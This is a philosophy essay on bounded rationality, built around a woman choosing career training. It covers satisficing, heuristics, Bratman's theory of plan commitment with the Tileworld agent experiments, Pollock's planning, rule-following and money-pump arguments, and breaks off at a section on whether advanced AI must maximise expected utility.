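As $\alpha$ grows without limit, she becomes an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. At $\alpha=3$, keeping to her default would score 5.32. Choosing the apprenticeship for certain would score only 5.26, because the penalty of 0.54 exceeds the gain. The 60% mixture scores 5.43, more than either.

Ortega and colleagues have much larger problems in mind than Ruth's, such as finding the longest straw in a huge, disordered pile. Leaving anything to chance seems odd when she has both numbers in front of her, but in a large problem the agent can draw options at random from its default distribution and accept each one with probability $e^{\alpha(U(x)-U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is the highest utility on offer. This procedure selects each option with exactly the probability given by the formula. If Ruth chose this way, she would take the first suggestion at $\alpha=0$,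 consider about three on average at $\alpha=3$, and about five at $\alpha=10$. The effort depends on how common good options are under the default, not on how many options there are.

But the agent needs to know roughly how good the best option is. If Ruth thought it was worth 7 rather than 5.8, her choice probabilities at $\alpha=3$ would be the same, but she would have to consider about 110 suggestions on average instead of three.

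The logarithm in the charge follows from a few assumptions, chiefly that rarer targets take more effort to find and that the effort of successive steps in narrowing a search adds up. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, compare the charge to the work needed to compress a gas. The assumptions are reasonable for random search but fit Ruth less well, because one phone call to an electrician could move her a long way from her default with hardly any effort, while a month of worrying might not move her at all. Ortega and colleagues' central assumption is that a single number, $\alpha$, can represent limits of every kind, which is doubtful for people.

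### Good enough, and simple rules

Herbert Simon proposed *satisficing* instead of searching for a maximum. *Bounded Agency* (Millgram 2019) describes this as setting a threshold for what is good enough and taking the first option that meets it. If Ruth sets her threshold at an expected utility of 5, she will take whichever training she considers first.

In the stricter version that Simon described, every possible outcome of an option has to be satisfactory. Suppose Ruth counts an outcome as satisfactory if it is at least as good as being back in the office, which she valued at 2. The apprenticeship fails this test because dropping out is worth 1, so she takes the web-design course, even though its expected utility is lower.

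Telling that an option is good enough is much easier than telling that it is the best. Ortega and colleagues point out that one can check whether an option is good enough by looking at it alone, while checking whether it is the best requires comparing it with all the others. Several helpers could each look through part of a list for Ruth, and any of them could stop the search by finding an option that is good enough.

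Sometimes a satisficer has a best threshold. Suppose job offers arrive one at a time and are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and looking into each one subtracts 0.2 from Ruth's total. She should accept the first offer worth at least 8, because at 8 the expected gain from seeing one more offer is exactly 0.2. If each look subtracted 0.8, the threshold would fall to 6. A satisficer with the right threshold is then also maximising expected utility. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that such calculations exist for certain problems, but object that the approach gave designers no general guidance, because it adjusted the threshold and left the rest of the agent's design unchanged. Ruth also doesn't know the range of offers, so she must guess a threshold and revise it.

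People often defend simple rules, or *heuristics*, as a way to save effort. Thorstad lists two such arguments in The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* (2024): heuristics often give fairly accurate answers with little effort, and people often can't carry out anything more complex. On either argument, a full calculation would still be better if people could do it without effort. He also lists a more surprising argument, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has done much to promote. In some environments, a simple rule predicts better than a complex one even if thinking takes no effort, because the complex rule overfits, meaning that it is fitted to accidents in the data as well as to real patterns.

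Suppose Ruth wants to predict how much an apprenticeship would raise her pay. The true average gain is £5,000 a year for people over forty and £6,000 for trainees of all ages. The college has records of thousands of trainees, but only four of them were over forty, and individual gains have a standard deviation of £4,000.

- If Ruth ignores age and uses the overall average, she will be wrong about the true average for her age group by £1,000.
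- If she uses only the four people over forty, her typical error will be £4,000 divided by the square root of four, or £2,000.

She does better by ignoring a fact that really does matter. Statisticians explain this by dividing the expected squared error of an estimate into two parts:

$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Ignoring age adds bias but removes a much larger variance. With sixteen people over forty in the records, the two methods would do equally well, and with more, Ruth should take age into account. Simple rules therefore do well if data are scarce and noisy and the ignored information makes only a modest difference. An investor who ignores past returns and splits money equally between funds may do well for the same reason.

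Other rules do well because of how the clues to a good choice are weighted. Someone using the take-the-best heuristic compares two options on the most reliable clue and moves to the next only if they tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such models non-compensatory, because lesser clues can never make up for a bad result on a better one. Suppose Ruth judges training by whether it leads to a recognised qualification, whether it is close to home and whether the hours suit her. If these deserve weights of 4, 2 and 1, the last two together can't outweigh the qualification, so she loses nothing by ignoring them when only one option offers it. If the weights are 4, 3 and 2, ignoring the last two could lead her to choose the wrong training, because together they outweigh the qualification.

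This dependence on surroundings is called *ecological rationality*. Thorstad writes in *Inquiry under bounds (Part 2)*, on The Brains Blog, that we should never ask whether a strategy is rational "full stop", because it is rational in environments where it performs well and irrational elsewhere. But it is hard to know which environment one is in. Copying what one's friends did may work for decades in a town with a steady trade and then fail when the main employer leaves.

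Ortega and colleagues describe the school of Gigerenzer and the economist Reinhard Selten as wanting to abandon general principles of optimality. The less-is-more argument doesn't require this. It shows that a simple rule can be more accurate, and accuracy matters because better predictions usually lead to better results. Someone who accepts the argument can stop calculating expected utilities when making decisions and still use expected utility to compare rules.

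### Thorstad on rational inquiry

Thorstad's book *Inquiry under bounds* keeps a maximising standard but applies it to inquiry, the activity of working out what to believe or do. He calls the view reason-responsive consequentialism. An inquiry is right if no alternative would promote more value and, like any rational act in his view, it must also be done for the right reasons. In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, he suggests measuring the value promoted as expected value, with probabilities drawn from all the agent's evidence. Many things can have value in themselves, including health, wealth, knowledge and understanding.

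Ruth should therefore spend an afternoon on salary tables if, on her evidence, nothing else she could do with the afternoon has a higher expected value. Whether her final preference is rational is a separate question. Thorstad says that people could have avoided many incoherent preferences only by inquiring irrationally. He does not deny that preferences ought to be coherent. But if Ruth would have to give up a month's sleep to make her preferences consistent, she may be right to leave them alone even if they are irrational.

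In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, Thorstad argues that a consequentialist view best explains why people should think longer about important matters and why they may trust only some quick judgements. He would defend someone who assumes a tree in his home town is a pine, but not someone who assumes a woman in a boardroom is a secretary. Both people use a quick rule based on what is usual, but Thorstad attributes the difference to the harm that the second assumption risks.

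He also uses the view to defend some habits that look like biases. Someone who has to guess when George Washington was born might start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and work backwards. The guess will tend to be too close to 1776. Thorstad argues that the method may still be fully rational, because it gives a fairly good answer for little effort.

In Syndicate's discussion of the book, Alexandra Peláez objects that inquiry has standards of its own. A shopper choosing a cereal who starts comparing scissors has gone wrong as an inquirer, whether or not she wastes time. Thorstad replies that such standards may exist, but that showing they determine what is rational requires a further argument.

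Z Quanbeck's objection is more serious. If value includes everyone's welfare, then reading celebrity gossip is almost always irrational, since one could be finding out how to do more good instead. The same would apply to Ruth's research into her own career. Thorstad answers that one can adopt a weaker form of consequentialism, or treat rationality as a matter of degree, so that Ruth's inquiry can be fairly rational without being the best possible. The second answer is more convincing, but it leaves a standard that can rank Ruth's ways of deciding without marking a point at which she is deciding well.

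### Virtues for limited thinkers

In *Bounded Thinking*, the philosopher Adam Morton doubts that any formula could guide people in handling their own limits. Problems are hard in so many ways, and people solve them in so many ways, that nobody can work out which abilities suit which situations. It is often difficult even to judge how hard a problem is. Ruth, for example, can't tell whether an afternoon's research will settle her choice, because that depends on what she finds. Morton concludes that rationality, in the sense of overseeing one's thinking by understanding it, is not a very helpful idea, and proposes intellectual virtues instead.

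According to a review of *Bounded Thinking* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Morton thinks of these virtues as more like knowledge than character. They are learnable abilities to do what suits the moment, given one's surroundings and what one can manage. Some sound like vices, such as ignoring evidence, tolerating a contradiction or not following an argument as far as one could. If Ruth has three days left to apply, she may be right to ignore a new report on the building trade because reading it would only distract her, though ignoring it a month earlier might have been laziness.

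Morton (2010), in *Human bounds*, also argues against taking theories of optimal behaviour in "watered-down bounded form", which can still require enormous amounts of computation. Bounded optimality illustrates the problem, since Russell and Subramanian define the best chess program for a small computer but can't say what it is. Morton adds that many accounts of human limits deal with the complexity of problems but leave out bungling. Ruth might pick an excellent method and then misread a column in the salary table, and a formula that assumes she carries out her program correctly doesn't account for such mistakes.

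But how can Ruth tell whether ignoring the report is a virtue or a vice? The review's answer is that people encourage one another to think well by praising decisions that turn out well and complaining about those that turn out badly. Since single results depend heavily on luck, people would need to look at many cases and have a way to add up the good and bad results. Expected utility is an obvious way to do this. Morton has a strong case against using it to guide one's thinking as it happens, but a weaker case against using it afterwards to decide which habits deserve praise.

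### Choosing without a utility function

Millgram raises a more basic objection to using expected utility as a measure. He argues that "just about nobody" meets the conditions for having a utility function, so most people have nothing definite to maximise. The list of options and considerations is also often open-ended. He therefore rejects the assumption, made by most writers on bounded rationality, that there is a correct way to decide which people find too slow or difficult. On his view, no correct method exists for heuristics to replace.

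Suppose Ruth can't say exactly how steady work compares with work she loves, and would accept any utility between 6 and 8 for steady work. The apprenticeship then has an expected utility between 5.0 and 6.6. The course, at 5.2, could be better or worse, and she can't find out which by doing more arithmetic.

The theory can still be useful without requiring that a person be able to compare every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this requirement as more of a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, and cites versions without it from as early as the 1960s. In such a version, Ruth can't rank the apprenticeship against the course, but she can still rule out staying in the office, which is worth 2, less than either of them on any figures she would accept. This helps with her vague preferences, but not with the options she has never thought of.

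The objection also matters less when the utilities come from outside the agent. In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the utility function is part of the designer's problem. The people who run a sorting office can decide how bad a missorted letter is, so the sorter needs no preferences of its own. Thorstad's standard depends on what is valuable rather than on what Ruth prefers, although somebody still has to weigh her health against her knowledge.

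Ortega and colleagues avoid the objection differently, by defining an agent's utilities in terms of what it tends to choose. They concede that one can construct an objective that makes any pattern of behaviour optimal. Their formula can therefore show how a limited agent trades utility against effort, but it can't show that Ruth is deciding well unless someone determines her utilities independently of her choices.

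Millgram suggests that philosophers stop measuring people against an ideal agent and study the varieties of limited agency one by one, much as early botanists studied plants. He looks for determination in an agent, by which he means the ability to stay on course. If he kicks a ball across a car park towards his car, a gust of wind may blow it off course, but if he walks there he will allow for the wind and go round any children in the way. Agents also have to withstand good reasons for giving up. A friend of his who has set aside a day a week for leisure must keep it free even though there is a convincing reason to do each task on her list that day.

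Different kinds of agent can function in different surroundings. Someone driven by a single goal, such as a social climber at a royal court, has nothing left to pursue when a revolution abolishes the nobility. An agent who does more of whatever feels good can adapt to that change, but may become addicted to a drug that someone driven only by goals or plans would resist. Millgram doubts that we can even make sense of an agent who could function everywhere, because changing that much would mean losing the goals or feelings that made it care what it did.

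By this standard, Ruth should worry less about the gap between 5.8 and 5.2 and more about what will keep her studying through her second winter. Expected-utility theory can account for this in her 0.8 chance of finishing the apprenticeship. It can also account for whether the course is still worth finishing, which determination alone does not. If work for electricians disappeared halfway through her training, a very determined Ruth might finish anyway.

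## When should a limited agent keep to a plan?

Suppose Ruth has chosen the apprenticeship. One evening in her second winter, when she is tired and behind with her coursework, a friend sends her an advertisement for the web-design course. If she got out her table and went over the whole choice again every time something reminded her of the alternative, she would have little time left to study. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed a theory of what a decision like Ruth's does for her once she has made it, and AI researchers have built parts of the theory into programs and tested them.

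### What a plan settles

Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. His first reason is that deliberating takes time, which is often short at the moment of action, so it helps to have decided earlier. His second is that people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later activities. Once Ruth has settled on classes every Tuesday evening, her sister can arrange to visit on Wednesdays, and Ruth can accept weekend work without checking whether it clashes.

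Plans can do this only if the agent is committed to them. *Commitment* means treating a choice as settled and not reopening it without a special reason. Ruth can want to go to class and also want to go to the cinema at the same hour, but she can't sensibly intend to do both. Bratman holds that a person's plans must be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, and that she must fill them in over time with the steps they need to work.

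In Bratman's own example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to decide how to get to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet an old friend then. His earlier decisions therefore leave him two options to compare, a taxi and a bus, instead of everything he might do on Sunday. He weighs speed and convenience against price only when choosing between these two.

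Plans also work better when they leave some details open. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, points out that someone may plan to do a job this afternoon but will rarely plan to do it at 3:07:13. Small differences in timing hardly affect how well a plan turns out, and leaving the exact time open makes a later plan less likely to conflict with this one. Ruth can therefore commit firmly to qualifying as an electrician without yet deciding how she will revise for the exams.

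### From the filter to the decision

Bratman and two AI researchers, David Israel and Martha Pollack, turned these ideas into the outline of a program. Bratman, Israel and Pollack, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), describe an agent that stores its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted and a library of recipes for action. It reasons about what to do in five steps:

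1. A *means-end reasoner* looks at each unfinished plan and proposes ways to complete it. If Ruth plans to pass an exam in June, it might propose revising in the evenings or taking a week's leave.
2. An *opportunity analyser* proposes options that arise from changes in the agent's surroundings, such as the friend's advertisement.
3. A *compatibility filter* compares every option with the plans already adopted. Options that fit go on to deliberation, and by default the agent ignores the rest.
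4. A *filter override* runs alongside the filter. It holds a list of conditions that are important enough to suspend a plan. If a conflicting option meets one of them, the agent deliberates about it after all and reopens the part of the plan that it conflicts with.
5. *Deliberation* weighs the remaining options against one another and adds the winner to the agent's plans.

The override only reopens a question, and the agent may well keep its plan. Both the filter and the override must use much less computation than deliberation does, or they would save nothing. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for instance, a filter that checks only whether two activities overlap in time and place. They also suggest a filter that uses quick but imperfect reasoning, which would sometimes let through an option that conflicts with a plan, or block one that doesn't.

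Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a dead video display and brings a new picture tube because she assumes the old one has burnt out. When she arrives, she discovers something unexpected. They call her cautious if she reopens her plan and bold if she carries on with it.

| What Rosie discovers | What she does | Does it pay? |
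|---|---|---|
| Someone had turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| She could repair the old tube, which would be slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, because deciding took more than the repair saved |
| She could repair the old tube, but it would soon fail again | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | No |
| There is a spare tube on site, worse than hers | Carries on | Yes |
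| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would hold up important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie installs the worse tube, and she would have chosen the other if she had thought about it. But thinking about it and switching would have been worse overall than carrying on, so Bratman and colleagues don't count this against her design.

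They also argue that no design could avoid every case in which Rosie's choice isn't worthwhile. If an agent could tell in advance which deliberations would lead to a worthwhile change, it could make the change without deliberating. A more sensitive override causes more wasted deliberation but fewer missed opportunities, so the designer has to judge which mistake does more harm. If new tubes are very expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever she finds another way to fix a display, even though this will sometimes waste her time. If two tubes are about equally good, she should fit the one she brought.

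### When reopening a plan pays

Suppose Ruth's plan includes a weekly class at a college on the far side of town. Comparing colleges again would take her an evening, and switching to a better one would save her ten evenings of travel over the rest of her training. If $p$ is the chance that she would find a better one, then her expected gain from reopening the question, in evenings, is:

$$10p-1$$

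Reopening the question benefits her on average only if $p$ is above 10%. In a random month, $p$ is 5%, so reopening it loses her half an evening on average. But one morning she sees a poster on the bus announcing that a college near her home has started to teach electrical work. Reading the poster takes no effort and raises $p$ to 40%, so reopening the question now gains her three evenings on average.

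The new college may be full or badly run, and Ruth will usually keep her plan. It still makes sense for her to make a habit of reopening the question when she sees a sign like this. Suppose such signs appear in one month out of ten. She would gain nothing by never reopening the question, lose half an evening a month by reopening it every month, and gain 0.3 evenings a month by reopening it only when she sees a sign. She would miss the one in five better colleges that come without a sign, but looking for those would take more time than it saved.

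Bratman and colleagues didn't specify which signs should trigger the override. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), Cariani proposes a general rule. He starts from an early program by Pollack and Marc Ringuette, which reopened its plan if a new goal was worth a fixed number of points more than the current one. That test works only for tasks with points. An agent could compare how desirable the two options are overall, which would work for any task, but making that comparison is most of deliberation, so the check would save very little of it.

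Cariani's solution is to compare options on the separate factors that make them desirable, using only factors that the agent knows at little or no cost. Let $d_i$ be an option's score on one such factor, and let $\tau_i$ be a margin set for that factor. The agent should reopen its plan if, for at least one factor:

$$d_i(\text{new option})-d_i(\text{current plan})>\tau_i$$

Ruth knows roughly how far away each college is without research. If her margin for distance is three miles and the new college is five miles closer, she should reconsider her choice of college, and only then look up pass rates and fees. Cariani compares a new option only with the agent's current answer to the same question, so the poster makes Ruth reconsider her college but not her career.

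Cariani leaves the size of the margins open, but the sums above suggest a way to choose them. Three miles is about right for Ruth if colleges closer by exactly that much turn out to be better one time in ten. An option that is a little better in every way is a harder problem for the rule. If the new college were two miles closer, slightly cheaper and slightly better taught, it might be much better overall without exceeding any single margin. Ruth could add a rough overall score as another factor, but that would make the check more like deliberation. Cariani has not tested his rule against others and calls for simulations to do so.

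### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Simpler rules have already been tested this way in Tileworld, a simulated grid built by Pollack and Ringuette. An agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. Holes appear and disappear as it works, so a plan can become useless before the agent finishes it. The grid represents practical tasks such as delivering messages around an office.

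In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran experiments in a simplified Tileworld, where an agent could fill a hole just by walking to it. They varied how fast the world changed, how long the agent took to plan, and how long it followed a plan before planning again. Their cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick. Their bold agent didn't reconsider until it had finished its plan, and a third kind fell between the two.

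Cariani reports that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering their plans, and that cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Longer planning times favoured bold agents, because cautious agents had to spend that time again each time they reconsidered.

These agents decided when to reconsider by how much time had passed. Cariani expects a filter to do better, because the passing of time is a poor sign that anything relevant has changed. Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, tested agents that used filtering. She first had to make Tileworld more complicated, because the original gave an agent very little to deliberate about. In the new version, the agent had to refuel and could stockpile tiles as well as fill holes. It got more points for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape, and it used fuel faster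 the more tiles it carried.

Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change. She ran each combination 51 times for 80,000 ticks, which makes nearly 8,000 runs. The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed one at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and the fastest. The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, reached a peak and then shrank. Pollack explains this by two effects:

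- In a slow world, few new options come up and there is time to consider them all, so filtering saves little. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options to consider and less time to do it in.
- In a very fast world, the agent can complete only a small share of the possible tasks, so ignoring a good one does more harm. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly everything.

Pollack's cautious agent never overtook the committed one, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's did in very fast worlds. The override may explain the difference. It lets even a strongly committed agent respond to an important change, while an agent that replans only at fixed intervals keeps walking towards a hole that has disappeared. Pollack's results support commitment with a few well-chosen exceptions, but only for agents on a grid, where there are few possible surprises and the designers know them all. AI agents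 built on language models also have to decide how often to replan, in much less predictable surroundings.

### Comparing plans instead of acts

Once Ruth has reopened a question, the textbook theory has her compare single acts, such as enrolling at one college or another. Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that she should compare plans instead.

In one of his examples, a driver has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Suppose delivering the gold is worth 10 and the silver 6. Each trip subtracts 1, and carrying both loads at once risks damaging the springs, for an expected loss of 4.

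| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Take the gold | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Take the silver | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Take both on one trip | 16 − 1 − 4 = 11 |
| Take the gold, then come back for the silver | 16 − 2 = 14 |

If the driver compares only single trips, overloading the truck is best. But if there is time for two trips, making both is better. Taking the gold by itself is a good choice only because it is part of the two-trip plan.

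A defender of the textbook theory could reply that the value of taking the gold should account for what the driver will do next. If she will return for the silver, taking the gold is also worth 14. This is correct, but it depends on the driver knowing what she will do next, and she usually knows this because she has a plan.

Pollock argues that there is usually no plan with the highest expected utility. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivering it to the first is worth 5, and delivering it to the second is worth 4. But a plan to deliver it to the second office and then recharge the battery might be worth 7, which is better than just delivering it to the first. Delivering it to the first office and then recharging would be better still. Since one can nearly always add another useful step to a plan, nearly every plan has a better competitor. If it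 were rational to adopt only a plan with no better competitor, the robot could hardly ever rationally adopt one.

The series would end with a plan covering everything the agent might do for the rest of its existence. Pollock calls this a universal plan, and no real agent could construct one. An agent that noticed only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to prepare for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock cites an estimate that the universe contains only 10⁷⁸ elementary particles.

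People manage without universal plans because they can ignore most of the situations they might get into. Pollock illustrates this with a puzzle about 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block from the table. The player earns $100 if the arm succeeds. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only one time in ten. The player can press a button 300 times, and can pay $1 to look at the table between presses.

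Everyone Pollock asked soon found the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look. The first press of a button is worth $53 on average. If it fails, the block must be greasy, so a second press is worth only $8, and there are enough buttons to use every turn on a first press. A program that plans for every state of knowledge the player could reach would have to cover more than 10⁷⁴⁰ states. None of the planning programs Pollock surveyed at the time could solve the puzzle.

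He proposes instead that an agent should improve the plans it already has. He calls this *locally global planning*. The agent's master plan, $M$, combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. A change, $C$, can add plans, remove them or do both, and $M\Delta C$ is the master plan after the change. The value of a change is the difference it makes to the expected value of the whole:

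$$MEV(C,M)=EV(M\Delta C)-EV(M)$$

A change is rational if this number is positive. Driving lessons might be worth little to Ruth in themselves, but worth a good deal once her master plan includes working as an electrician, because electricians drive to their jobs. The same lessons would make the master plan worse if the only free slot was on Tuesday evening. Sometimes she must remove one plan to add another. If a truck driver plans to fill up at one petrol station and then hears of a cheaper one, adding a second stop would be pointless, so the driver has to drop the first.

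An agent planning this way starts with a plan that is good enough to act on and keeps improving it for as long as the agent exists. This resembles Simon's satisficing, but Pollock's agent has no set threshold. It provisionally adopts any plan that is better than doing nothing and replaces it when it finds a better one, whereas a satisficer would keep a plan that met its threshold.

The proposal works only if the agent can judge a change without reconsidering its whole life. Pollock assumes that the value of two plans combined is usually the sum of their separate values, and that the agent can detect the exceptions with a manageable amount of reasoning. This seems right for Ruth's driving lessons, but it is less clear for a decision such as having a child, which would affect nearly everything else she has planned.

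His rule also determines only which changes are improvements, not how long to spend looking for them. If Ruth followed it alone, she might spend every evening looking for improvements to her master plan. Bratman's filter and override fill this gap by determining when she should look, and Pollock's comparison then determines whether she should make the change.

### Moral rules as defaults

Moral rules can save thought, much as plans do. Someone who doesn't lie need not work out the consequences of every possible lie. Agrawal and Danks, in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, assume for the sake of argument that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and ask how people with limited time and information should try to choose it. They recommend following *maxims*, simple principles that usually lead to the right act and that a person may override in certain circumstances.

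They compare maxims to the principles that chess players learn, such as controlling the centre of the board. A good player follows this principle most of the time because nobody can calculate every line of play, but will give up the centre for a forced checkmate in three moves.

A person with a maxim has to decide whether to think about overriding it and, if she does think about it, whether to go ahead. Agrawal and Danks treat the first decision as a question about the value of computation. Suppose following the maxim is worth 0. Overriding it is equally likely to gain $2x$ or to lose $2x$, and by thinking for a while she can find out which. If she finds that it would gain, she overrides the maxim, and otherwise she follows it. The value of thinking, before she subtracts what it costs her, is therefore:

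$$\tfrac12(2x)+\tfrac12(0)=x$$

If the effort of thinking lowers the agent's utility by 1, she should follow the maxim when $x$ is 0.5 and stop to think when $x$ is 10. In one example, a friend asks where his weapon is, and you know but would prefer him not to have it. Ordinarily, it is a close call whether you should even consider lying. If the friend has become ill and you believe he will hurt someone, far more is at stake, so you should consider lying and probably do it.

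Some maxims are also useful because a little thought can be worse than none. Agrawal and Danks use the example of Russian roulette, in which a player has five chances in six of a small thrill and one in six of death. Suppose someone decides by imagining a few possible outcomes and averaging them. Even if she imagines ten, there is a 16% chance that none will be fatal, in which case she will decide to play. She would do better to refuse without thinking. Agrawal and Danks use a similar argument to defend strong taboos, such as the one against incest, which people uphold even when they can't say what harm would result.

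The simple model assumes that thinking always gives the right answer. If it can give the wrong one, people have more reason to follow a maxim. Suppose overriding the maxim is equally likely to gain 20 or lose 60, and the person's conclusions are right three times out of four. When she concludes that she should override it, her expected result is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 60 = 0. So she gains nothing by thinking it over, even though the stakes are high. People should therefore hold most firmly to a rule when breaking it by mistake would do great harm and they are tempted to break it for bad reasons.

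Agrawal and Danks intend their account to answer the charge of "rule worship", that people who live by rules will follow them even when they know something else would be better. But they mainly explain why a person needn't stop to check. They quote a case from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001. If the promiser had to work this out, one extra unit would hardly be worth the effort. But if she already knows the figures, she has nothing left to work out, and on their account she should break the promise, whereas Ross thought she should keep it.

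### Why not break the plan when breaking it looks better?

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart first made the charge of rule worship against utilitarians who judge acts by rules and rules by their consequences. He asked why, if consequences are what matter, anyone should follow a rule when they can see that breaking it would do more good. Bratman recognises that his theory faces the same question. He holds that a habit of keeping to plans is reasonable if it serves the agent's rational desires well enough in the long run, and that acting on a reasonable habit is itself reasonable. Philosophers call this two-tier consequentialism because consequences justify the habit and the habit justifies the act.

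The question of whether to keep to a plan usually doesn't arise, because the agent can't see that breaking it would be better. Bratman divides the cases by what the agent learns after making the plan. If Ruth learns that her college has closed, she must reconsider, because she can't rationally intend something she believes to be impossible. If she learns of another reason in favour of her plan, she normally needn't reconsider. The cases in between give an agent some reason to reconsider, as when Bratman arrives at a theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected. People can't deliberate about every such case without getting "hopelessly tangled up", so they rely on habit.

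Bratman adds that it is often better not to reconsider a plan, even if one would have changed one's mind, because reconsidering takes time and would upset other plans. It also helps to be known as someone who keeps to plans. A friend will go to more trouble to meet Ruth for lunch if she rarely cancels, and Ruth will find it easier to make sacrifices early in her training if she can rely on herself to finish it.

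When it is obvious to the agent that reconsidering is worth the trouble, Bratman holds that she must do so, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement. He distinguishes "reasonable stability" from stubbornness. His two-tier theory applies only when habit determines whether she reconsiders, and habit no longer determines this once the answer is obvious.

The philosopher Edward McClennen thinks that Bratman should not have given way, and supports this with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a while but do no lasting harm. In McClennen's version, a machine checks that you have the intention and can carry it out. The money is in your account by morning, so by the afternoon you have nothing to gain by drinking. If you can foresee that you won't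 drink, you can't form the intention, and you don't get the money. McClennen recommends being "resolute", which means adopting a policy of carrying out such plans and then drinking the toxin. Someone with this policy would get the million dollars and be ill for an afternoon.

Bratman replies that drinking the toxin would be silly once the money is in the bank, and that a person who sees this has no answer to Smart. He accepts that resolute people might do better in such cases, but he objects that a resolute person would have to believe both that her habits are justified by their results and that she should ignore an overwhelming argument from results this time.

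He suggests, however, that this problem may not arise for someone designing a machine. The designer can build in whichever policy for reconsidering works best in the long run, even if it sometimes makes the machine keep to a plan it would be better to drop. The designer reasons about consequences only once, when choosing the policy, so no later argument about a particular act conflicts with that reasoning. If resolute machines get better results, that is reason enough to build them.

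Bratman later looked for a reason to keep to a plan even at the moment of temptation. Millgram's review of Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* explains that Bratman found one in self-government. People care about running their own lives, and planning is central to how they do it, so each time they keep to a plan they have a further reason to do so.

Millgram doubts that people care about self-government as much as the argument requires. They have children, take jobs that subject them to an employer's whims, and rearrange their days by mobile phone almost minute by minute. He also points out that a battalion commander following orders needs consistent plans as much as anyone, though the commander is not self-governing. If the commander and Ruth both go wrong by planning badly, the explanation ought to be the same for both. This is a strong objection to self-government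 as a general reason for keeping to plans, though self-government may still be a good reason for someone who cares about running her own life.

Ruth may not need it, because Bratman's earlier reply contains an exception that fits her well. On a winter evening when she is tired and behind with her coursework, giving up the apprenticeship may seem obviously right to her. But her tiredness is a special reason to distrust that judgement, and so is how much less convincing the same thought seemed in September. She could decide now to reconsider the apprenticeship only after a week's rest, or only if someone who knows the trade agrees that she should. If leaving still looks clearly better after that, neither Bratman's theory nor Pollock's gives her any reason to stay.

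## Does the risk of being exploited force an agent to maximise expected utility?

Ruth can enrol, keep to her timetable and reopen the question now and then without settling whether steady work is worth 6 or 7 to her. Some decision theorists and AI researchers think this is risky. They argue that if her choices don't fit those of an expected-utility maximiser, someone could offer her a series of trades that she would accept one by one and that would be certain to leave her worse off.

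### The money pump

Suppose Ruth is choosing between three colleges and ranks them on three points:

| College | Distance | Teaching | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A student follows a simple rule of preferring whichever of two colleges is better on more points. A beats B on distance and teaching, B beats C on distance and hours, and C beats A on teaching and hours. So she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She has a place at A, and the colleges charge £1 for a transfer.

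1. She prefers C to A, so she pays £1 to move to C.
2. She prefers B to C, so she pays £1 to move to B.
3. She prefers A to B, so she pays £1 to move to A.

She now has what she started with, minus £3, and is willing to make the same trades again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, and they call an agent *exploitable* if it would accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss.

To get from here to expected utility, one needs the consistency conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. There are four of these axioms:

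- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, then it also prefers a gamble between A and some third option to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it would give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A were high enough, but not if the chance were too low.

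An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves like an expected-utility maximiser, and the AI theorists Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky used this fact to make predictions about advanced AI. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) reconstructs their argument from three premises: an agent that breaks any of the axioms is exploitable, advanced AI will not be exploitable, and knowing that a system behaves like a maximiser helps us predict what it will do. He thinks all three are false.

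### Which axioms do money pumps support?

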